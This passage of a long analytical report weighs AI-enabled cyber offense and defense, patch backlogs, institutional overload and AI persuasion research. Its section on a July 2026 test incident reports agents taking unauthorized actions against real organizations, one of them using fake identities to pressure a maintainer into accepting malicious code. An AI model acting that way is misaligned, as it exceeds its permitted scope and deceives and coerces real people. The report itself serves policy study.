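GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and KBY Technologies reports that its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. The table applies the formula to both times.

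| Median time to detect an intruder | 15.4-hour attack | 5.3-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.5% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 64% | 86% |
| 11 days | 96% | 99% |

Opus 4.6 took about two hours to detect the attacker on the corporate network. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a median detection time of 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. A company that takes 11 days is hardly better off than one with no monitoring. For a company that takes two hours, a faster attacker is a serious problem, because cutting the attack time by two-thirds makes success about 30 times as likely.

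The formula probably overstates the benefit of speed, since an attacker who does the same work in fewer hours produces more detectable activity per hour. It also treats an attack as over once it is detected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders could probably detect attacks like those on Zero Energy, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

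A defender can also remove weaknesses before an attack begins. AI has made finding them, the first step, much faster. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks such vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

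At a constant share of 1.4%, doubling the total number of flaws also doubles the number exploited, from roughly 700 to 1,400. However, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws. The two accounts may measure different things. A flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so the number of exploited flaws can double without a similar rise in the number of victims.

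Software developers are fixing security flaws much faster than they did until recently. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. The volunteers and companies that maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

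Smaller software projects are finding it harder to keep up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its models to find flaws in widely used software, and a public ledger tracks what happens to them. In a critical review of the ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). On those numbers, maintainers have fixed about 4%.

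That figure probably makes the program look worse than it is. Some reports are recent, some fixes may not have reached the ledger, and a few reported flaws may be duplicates or too minor to matter. But even if the true share of flaws fixed were five times as high, four in five would still be open. Other people can use their own models to find the same flaws, so users remain exposed while a report waits in a volunteer's inbox for six months.

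Large companies have an easier time because they can assign staff to the problem. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a recent effort in which more than 250 people found and fixed flaws across the company as urgently as they would in an emergency. OpenAI cautions that its progress chart may count a flaw as done even if no one has independently checked the fix after installation.

A released fix also protects customers only once they install it. The best-known measurements of this delay predate the current models. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws known to be under attack, and about 8% were still open after a year. Mandiant calculated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. At those speeds,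 most organizations were still exposed when the attacks began. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

Releasing a fix can increase the danger for those who don't install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Models make this comparison faster.

Finding more flaws can therefore leave an organization worse off if it cannot install fixes faster. Suppose a hospital can install 500 fixes a year and has 1,000 flaws in its systems, 14 of which attackers exploit. If the hospital cannot tell which 14, it leaves about seven of them open. If the number of flaws doubles and the hospital still installs 500 fixes, attackers exploit 28 flaws and the hospital leaves about 21 of them open. The real effect should be smaller, since a single update can fix hundreds of flaws and public lists of flaws under attack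 help staff decide what to fix first. Both help much less with equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

Cryptography is an extreme case of a defense that takes years to replace. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, after the companies told the government about weaknesses their models had found. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the details. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because others will make the same discoveries. The long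 replacement time supports caution about disclosing details. Encryption is built into browsers, bank cards, cars and industrial equipment, and the NCSC's 2025 timetable for moving to methods that resist quantum computers gives organizations until 2035. New encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody copied and stored before the change. If models found a practical attack on a common method, a few months' warning would cover only a small part of the time needed to replace it.

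### Why averages hide the weakest organizations

If nine in ten hospitals install a fix in two days and the tenth takes 300, the median is two days and the average is about 32. Neither figure shows that one hospital in ten is still exposed to an attacker who starts on the fifth day. It would be more useful to report the share of hospitals still exposed when attacks usually begin, and what those hospitals have in common.

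The organizations that are slow to install updates are often the ones people depend on most. TechInformed notes that hospitals, school districts, water utilities and local governments often lack the capacity to run advanced cyber models. They may have two or three people looking after everything from email to door locks. A hospital may be unable to update a scanner until the manufacturer approves the change, and nurses may need to keep using it in the meantime. In a factory or water plant, the controllers may be decades old, and installing an update can mean stopping the process they control.

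The NCSC had earlier forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. It now advises organizations that are falling behind to plan to replace or remove any old internet-facing system they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. New Zealand's NCSC also singles out old systems and industrial equipment, and recommends reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach. Disconnecting a machine is one of the few defenses that work against flaws nobody has found yet, and it costs less than most security products. But it can also mean losing remote access, and engineers connected many industrial systems to the internet so that one person could look after several distant sites.

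Companies that manage security for many customers can help small organizations, because they can afford experts and advanced models that a rural hospital cannot. TechInformed points out that this moves risk to the intermediary. If one firm has administrator access to 200 hospitals, an attacker who breaks into it may reach all of them, so the hospitals' failures are no longer independent. An average across the 200 would look better every year until an attacker breached the firm.

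### Who should have the strongest models

Anthropic has no plans for a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limits some cyber tools to defenders it has vetted. These limits are meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that is "potentially temporary". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had used the phrase in August, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Brockman's *The Defender's Window* described that incident as a preview of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do.

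OpenAI argues that defenders are ahead because they can show a model their own source code and can use the latest models, while attackers have to rely on open-weight ones. Access to the latest models can be a very large advantage even when the lead is only a few months, because models are improving quickly. AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although OpenAI released it only about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular found that success on the easiest challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra.

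Those who favor wide access reply that restrictions mostly hold back honest users. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of these attacks used new kinds of weakness. So criminals are managing without the best models, while a small software company or volunteer maintainer that fails vetting loses a tool that could have found those familiar weaknesses first. Vetting also tends to favor large companies, which can more easily wait and fill in the forms.

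The adaptation window can be used to compare early access for selected defenders with wide access. Suppose a defense takes 12 months to prepare and attackers get a new capability five months after selected defenders do. Society is then exposed for seven months. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers get it five months sooner, so wide access reduces the exposure only if it shortens preparation by more than five months. That could happen where finding flaws is the slow part, as it may be for a small software company with its own programmers. It seems unlikely for a hospital that already has a long list of fixes to install.

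A developer can release a model that helps anyone review code but refuses to attack a network, in which case attackers don't gain the full five months. How much they gain depends on how hard the refusals are to bypass, and on whether the model can tell a security test from a crime when the request may be the same in both cases. It therefore looks better to give wide access to a model with strong safeguards, and limit the version without them to vetted users, than to apply one rule to everybody.

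Government agencies have mostly stressed how little time is left. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would transform both attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Security agencies have a reason to lean toward alarm, because people blame them more often for attacks they failed to predict than for false alarms. But the rise since September fits the warning, although the phrase "marked rise" doesn't specify its size.

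NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed the Zero Energy results in December. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic standards. It also cautions against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. The evidence does not support much stronger claims than these. The agency expects open models to have similar abilities during 2027 and considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

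The agencies and OpenAI agree on most of what defenders should do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for models: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. The evidence is strongest for strengthening systems in advance. Results for automated response are mixed, since some agents made servers unreachable or locked themselves out. A hospital would therefore be right to keep a person in charge of disconnecting its systems.

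RUSI, a London defense think tank, expects that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will go to whoever can add something that AI cannot, such as rare skills or a person on the inside. A hospital's own staff have a skill of this kind that no outside attacker has, because they know which ward can manage for an hour without its computers.

Funding for the weakest organizations has begun to arrive. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized models, training and technical support for essential services around the world. The United States alone has roughly 100,000 hospitals, school districts, community water systems and local governments. Split evenly among them, the money would come to about $10,000 each, enough for a great deal of computing but only a few weeks of a security specialist's time.

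## Institutions: how much review, fraud and persuasion they can absorb

A shortage of staff time also limits organizations whose job is to judge things. Journals decide which papers are sound, courts settle disputes, election bodies count votes and hear challenges, banks check customers' identities, regulators inspect products, and emergency managers decide when to evacuate a town. Their defense is their ability to check what comes in, decide what to do about it, and correct wrong decisions. AI can strain these abilities by making papers, complaints and fake identities much easier to produce.

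### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office receives 1,200 cases a month and can handle 1,000. If *λ* is the number that arrive each month and *μ* the number that staff can handle, the backlog after *t* months is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

It grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. A new case then waits *B*/*μ*, or 2.4 months.

AI can also speed up the handling of cases. If it makes the staff 20% faster, they can handle 1,200 cases a month and the backlog stops growing, but a new case still waits two months. To clear the backlog within another year, they would need to handle 1,400 a month. If arrivals double every two years, even a 50% gain in capacity, to 1,500 cases a month, would keep up with them for only about eight months.

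Tools usually speed up only part of the work. If a fraction *f* of staff time goes on tasks that a model makes *s* times as fast, capacity rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If reading files takes 60% of the time spent on a case and a model makes the reading three times as fast, capacity rises by 67%. Even instant reading would raise capacity to only two and a half times its original level, because somebody still has to hear both sides and decide. The people who file cases may not have this limit.

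Delays begin before arrivals exceed capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one person handling random arrivals, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is capacity and *λ* is the arrival rate. With a capacity of 1,000 cases a month, that is about seven hours when 900 arrive, three days when 990 arrive, and a month when 999 arrive. An office therefore has almost no room for a surge if its staff are never idle, even though it may look efficient.

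Staff under pressure may lower their standards instead. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 monthly cases are fraudulent. Careful staff review 1,000 cases and catch 95% of the fraud in them, so they approve about eight fraudulent cases. Hurried staff review all 1,200 but catch only 75% of the fraud, so they approve 50. No backlog forms, so a manager who tracks only waiting times would think the office was doing well. Hasty decisions also create more work. If one decision in ten comes back as an appeal, the monthly workload rises from 1,200 cases to about 1,330.

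Some institutions have no spare capacity even without AI. According to the Ministry of Justice, the Crown Court in England and Wales, which tries serious crimes, had almost 77,000 open cases at the end of March 2025, about 11% more than a year earlier. In July 2025, an official review by Brian Leveson, a retired judge, recommended trying some defendants without a jury to save time. If arguments about faked evidence make trials longer, they will add to a backlog that AI did not cause.

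### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, is an unusually well-measured case of overload. Writing for arXiv, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Volunteer moderators screen the papers, and the September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

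On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers. He said these submissions can delay good papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may nevertheless have held back several thousand papers. In 2024, submissions rose by about 18% from September to October, to roughly 24,200, and the same rise in 2026 would have brought the total to about 47,500. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on only one earlier year.

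A limit of this kind has a modest effect even if everyone obeys it. If 5% of submitters send five papers a month and everyone else sends one, a limit of two a month cuts the total by 12.5%. At the growth rate of the past two years, submissions would return to their old level in about five months.

The limit is also easy to get around, because it applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to its co-authors. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that paper mills, which sell fake research, can do the same. Meanwhile, a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work has to hold one back. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an honest author's monthly allowance.

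Avasthi would rather have authors attach their data, code and a record of how they used AI, and have machines check these first. This would increase how much moderators can handle, while arXiv's limit only reduces their load. Building these checks would take time, and arXiv describes its limit as a stopgap while it improves its tools. A rule's great advantage as a defense is that it can take effect the day an institution announces it. But it has to restrict something easy to count, such as uploads per person, and people who want to evade it can change that count without sending fewer bad papers.

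Other rules have different drawbacks. arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output. This punishes only offenders, but it requires "incontrovertible evidence" (CERN Courier, 2026), which takes time to find. SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). A ban on a topic is quick to apply, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones.

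Total submissions are a poor measure of whether arXiv's limit works. If the limit mostly stops bad papers, moderators could have less work even as the total rises. The hours moderators spend and the time good papers wait would be more useful measures.

### Fraud

Counting cases can also hide a rise in fraud losses. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in March 2025 that consumers had lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The number of fraud reports barely changed, at about 2.6 million, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. That means roughly 990,000 people lost money, compared with about 700,000 in 2023.

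These figures count only people who noticed and reported the fraud, and do not measure how much of the increase was due to AI. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals' use of AI for scams is well documented but that systematic data on how common and harmful it is remain limited.

Criminals who imitate customers better may be a bigger problem for a bank than more attempts at fraud. Suppose a bank processes a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000, so staff have about 1,090 alerts to check. If the number of fraudulent payments doubles, they have about 1,180, only 8% more. Suppose instead that AI helps criminals imitate customers so well that the software has to flag five honest payments in 1,000 to catch the same share of fraud. Staff then have about 5,090 alerts a day, fewer than 2% of which are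 fraud. The bank can hire more people, delay payments or let more fraud through.

### Persuasion in trials

Persuasion can do harm without adding to an institution's caseload, because it changes what voters and officials want the institution to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 AI models, and rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

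The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions 11.8 points relative to a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but instructing them to do this reduced accuracy, and the share of accurate claims by the March version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point.

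In the same study, adding a separate model trained to pick the reply most likely to persuade raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the leading models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI away from a determined campaign.

These experiments did not compare the models with skilled people, who are the relevant baseline for a campaign that already employs canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters spent about eight hours researching the issues and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

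The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still larger, but a campaign that relied on a single conversation early in the year would have little effect left by polling day.

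Opinions are also only a rough guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking to AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss AI's ability to mobilize supporters.

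### From a trial to an election

An experiment can measure how far a conversation moves someone who has agreed to take part. To change an election, a campaign also has to reach enough people, and the effect has to last until they vote. If *r* is the share of voters who have such a conversation, *e* the share of those whose vote it changes, and *s* the share of that effect that survives until polling day, the share of all votes that change is

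$$r \times e \times s$$

Suppose a conversation with an AI changes one vote in 20. If 2% of voters have such a conversation and 15% of the effect lasts until they vote, only 0.015% of votes change, or 1,500 out of ten million. If 20% of voters have one in the last week and the whole effect lasts, 1% of votes change, or 100,000. Each vote switched between two candidates changes the margin by two. The same ability to persuade could therefore be trivial or decisive, depending on how many voters it reaches and how much of the effect lasts. If both sides use AI, some of their gains will cancel out.

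Reach is the hardest part to estimate. Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, and few voters may want to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. It still concluded that the threat to democracy was small at the time, because campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than AI persuasion. That could change quickly, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and a developer that trained its own chatbot to favor one side would already have an audience.

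Researchers have also tested chatbots that argue for real candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effect was even larger when the researchers repeated the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. But such a shift may not change a vote, since an American who moves from 10 to 14 will probably still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. None of these studies provides evidence that AI has changed the result of an election.

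### Warnings and fact-checks

A short warning seems to help people resist political persuasion by AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present facts selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% on average and did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

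The effect may be smaller than that figure suggests. The warning reduced the average change by 2.1 points, from 8.4 points without a warning, so on that measure the reduction was closer to a quarter. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and a campaign that wanted to mislead voters would not show one. Chatbot companies could display it, but users might soon learn to ignore it, as they do with cookie notices.

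Fact-checks can also work. In experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found in 2021 that reading a fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But fact-checkers would struggle to keep up with AI, which made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the comparison with debaters. A fact-checker who can check ten claims a day would need almost four days for one conversation, and would never see most private conversations.

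Participants could not check the other side's claims themselves. Their sense that it had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

AI can also make checking faster. For the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated more than 460,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). At an hour per claim, a person working full time would have needed more than 200 years. A chatbot company could run such a checker on its own model's answers before users see them, but a campaign running an open-weight model has no reason to check its model's claims.

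### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, one person's decision stopped an attack by an AI agent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI gave several models a cyber challenge and internet access, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

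AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour, and its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

One refusal is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. Even if each maintainer had a 95% chance of refusing, an attacker who tried 50 projects would have about a 92% chance of getting into at least one. The same volunteers also have more and more AI-generated flaw reports to read, and hurried reviewers make more mistakes. A project could require a second person to approve code from newcomers, which would help if that person actually read it, but would double the reviews needed for each of those changes.

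### Trust, authority and will

The maintainer needed the will to resist pressure. Other defenses need public trust, or the authority to make people comply. These qualities are hard to measure, which is one reason military forecasters neglected them in Ukraine and Afghanistan. They matter most in a crisis, but surveys usually measure them in calm periods, when people can say they would follow an order without having to do it.

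Whether people follow official instructions also depends on what other people do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how two almost identical groups can behave in opposite ways. Suppose a town of 100 people is ordered to evacuate. One person will leave regardless, a second will leave once one person has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on, until everyone has left. If the second person instead waits until two people have gone, only the first person leaves. A survey of the town's trust in its officials would give nearly the same average in both cases.

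More trust in institutions can do harm. People who trust officials will follow their bad decisions, and a fraudster who impersonates a bank benefits from its customers' trust.

Assessors can still measure what institutions and the public do under pressure. The table gives some examples. In the petition experiments, changes in opinion were a poor guide to changes in behavior, which is a reason to prefer behavioral evidence to surveys.

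| Question | Tempting measure | More defensible measure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a journal catch bad papers? | Number of reviewers | Share of planted flawed papers that reviewers reject | Reviewers who expect a test are more careful |
| Can a bank correct a mistake? | Size of the fraud team | Share of stolen money it recovers, and how fast | Depends on how soon victims notice |
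| Do a court's standards hold as cases increase? | Average waiting time | Waiting time together with the share of decisions that judges overturn | Leaves out people who cannot afford to appeal |
| Will officials act in time? | Their legal powers | Time they take to decide in an unannounced drill | Nobody's career is at risk in a drill |
| Will people follow an evacuation order? | Trust in surveys | Share who left in past emergencies | The next emergency may be different |

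Each of these measures covers one task, and a good result on one may not carry over to another. A city whose residents are used to hurricanes might evacuate smoothly for one but do badly in an unfamiliar emergency. An election body can count every vote correctly and still fail if the losing side does not believe the result. To judge that risk, an assessor could look at whether losing candidates in earlier close elections conceded and accepted recounts, though a single candidate who refuses could make that record a poor guide.

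## Putting attack and defense into one estimate

Analysts most often combine attack and defense by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat is the chance that somebody attacks in a given period, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of a ransomware attack in a year, 30% of such attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is the product of the three, or $150,000 a year. A defense that cut vulnerability to 5% would save $125,000 a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that per year.

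Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticized several methods based on this formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. Cox's main objection is that the three terms depend on one another. Attackers look for weak targets, so threat tends to be high where vulnerability is high. Suppose half of a region's hospitals have a 10% chance of an attack and an 80% chance that it succeeds, while the other half have chances of 2% and 20%. Multiplying the averages (6% and 50%) gives a 3% chance of a successful attack per hospital, but the true figure is 4.2%. If every clinic in the region has a 7% chance of an attack and a 50% chance that it succeeds, each clinic's risk is 3.5%. The formula would wrongly rank the clinics as riskier than the hospitals.

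A common cause can also raise all three terms together. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. It concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the harm, partly because the three increases compound. For illustration, if each rose by 30%, the expected harm would rise by about 120%. The paper doesn't quantify its conclusions, and those about attempts and severity are more tentative than the one about success.

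Vulnerability is also ambiguous unless the analyst specifies how the attacker behaves. Suppose a network's staff are away one day in ten, and an attack would succeed 90% of the time on those days and 10% of the time on other days. The network's vulnerability is 18% against an attacker who picks a day at random and 90% against one who waits until staff are away.

### An attacker who adapts

Say attackers can use route A, which succeeds 20% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 10% of the time. In the past, 80% of attacks have used A. A new defense cuts A's success rate to 2%. The table compares a model that keeps the 80-to-20 split with one in which attackers always take the best route.

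| | Before the defense | After the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | 18% | 3.6% |
| Best route | 20% | 10% |

In the fixed-split model, the defense removes four-fifths of the risk. If attackers adapt, they all switch to B, so the defense removes only half.

The benefits of separate defenses also can't simply be added together. If attackers always take the best route, cutting A to 2% lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, while cutting only B to 2% doesn't lower it at all, because nobody was using B. Doing both lowers the risk by 18 points. A planner who scored each defense separately would never buy the one for B.

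Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses accordingly. If the attacker simply wants to do as much harm as possible, the defender solves

$$\min_{d}\;\max_{a}\; V(a,d)\,C(a,d)$$

where *V* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds against defense *d*, and *C* is the loss if it does. Suppose the same budget could instead cut both routes to 8%. The fixed-split model prefers to concentrate on A, since that gives a risk of 3.6% rather than 8%. The two-level model prefers to cover both routes, since that gives 8% rather than 10%.

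The right model depends on how many attackers switch routes. If half of them switch to the best route and the rest keep to the old split, concentrating on A gives a risk of 6.8% and is still the better choice. Covering both routes becomes better once more than about 69% switch. Criminals have habits and may not notice a new defense for months. Some may also give up. If no attacker tries a route that works less than 15% of the time, defending A stops all the attacks, and even the fixed-split model overestimates the risk.

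What attackers can learn in advance matters too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attack plans, the first with a 30% chance of success and the second with a 60% chance. Without any defense, a success would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. These are the expected deaths in the two most sensible cases, worked out from their figures:

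| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against the second plan | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the second plan will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker uses the first plan if both would work. A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the option with the least harmful worst case, which is to defend against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimization. It can be a poor choice if the worst case is very unlikely, since defending against both plans doubles the expected deaths in the first row.

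They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because they give up when they learn that neither plan will work. In their figures, full information lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72% but raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. AI models that can study many targets cheaply would presumably move attackers toward the lower rows of the table.

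### The US bioterrorism risk assessment

The US government ran into this problem in its first large assessment of biological terrorism, which the Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each stage of an attack. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, including those that represented the terrorists' decisions. The assessment then grouped the agents by priority to guide spending on defense.

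The department asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. The council's 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, found that the method treated terrorists' decisions as random events, which works for natural disasters but not for people who observe the defenses and adjust. The council argued that the probability that an adversary chooses a particular action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

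The council proposed three ways to calculate those choices. The first was a decision model that ordinary software could run. The second was a three-level model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds to what it sees, and the defender reacts with the resources it has bought. The third was a game-theoretic model that allowed for chance in the outcomes.

Its other criticisms would apply to many AI risk models. The assessment reported only relative risks. If two agents were expected to cause 800 and 200 deaths, their shares would be 80% and 20%. A vaccine program that halved both death tolls would leave the shares unchanged, so the published result would show no benefit. The disease model also needed data that did not exist for many of the agents. The council wanted a simpler, more transparent tool that could quickly test new assumptions. It advised against using the assessment for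 decisions until the department had corrected it.

The department had asked experts for a range of possible probabilities at each branch, and the council said that using the average would give the same answer. This simplification works only if uncertainty about one step is unrelated to uncertainty about the next. Otherwise, multiplying the averages can understate the attacker's chance of success, as it does when badly run networks make every step easier.

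In May 2008, the Department of Homeland Security sent a letter responding to the draft's call to discard the department's assessment, along with a poll of risk experts. After the final report came out, the department said it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates.

Brown and Cox quote defenders of the older approach, who argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or a terrorist. An expert could in principle allow for the attacker's adaptation when estimating a probability, but would then have to give a new estimate for every defense under consideration, because each one changes what the attacker does. Experts are more useful for estimating what attackers want and know, and a model can then use those estimates to predict attackers' choices.

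### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. They trace how failures could combine and multiply or add the failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have turned this into a procedure for AI developers, evaluators and regulators:

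1. Assessors list what the system can do, what it knows and what it can reach, and identify hazards that could follow.
2. They trace pathways from those features to harm in society.
3. They place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten, using test results, theory and expert judgment. They also record their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

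The method's main strength is that a critic can see which assumption produced a rating. It also makes assessors look for hazards beyond the familiar ones. Its main weakness, which Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, is that an AI model's parts don't have known failure rates, as pumps and valves do. A model may also behave differently after an update, or fail in a way that nobody put in the diagram.

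Broad ranges reflect this uncertainty, but multiplying them produces a much broader one. Suppose assessors expect 100 to 1,000 attacks a year, a success rate of 1% to 10%, and a loss of $1 million to $10 million per successful attack. The annual loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, the extremes are unlikely, and a fiftyfold range would be more typical. That may be narrow enough to tell a huge risk from a trivial one, but not to decide whether a $50 million defense is worth buying.

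### From benchmark scores to probabilities

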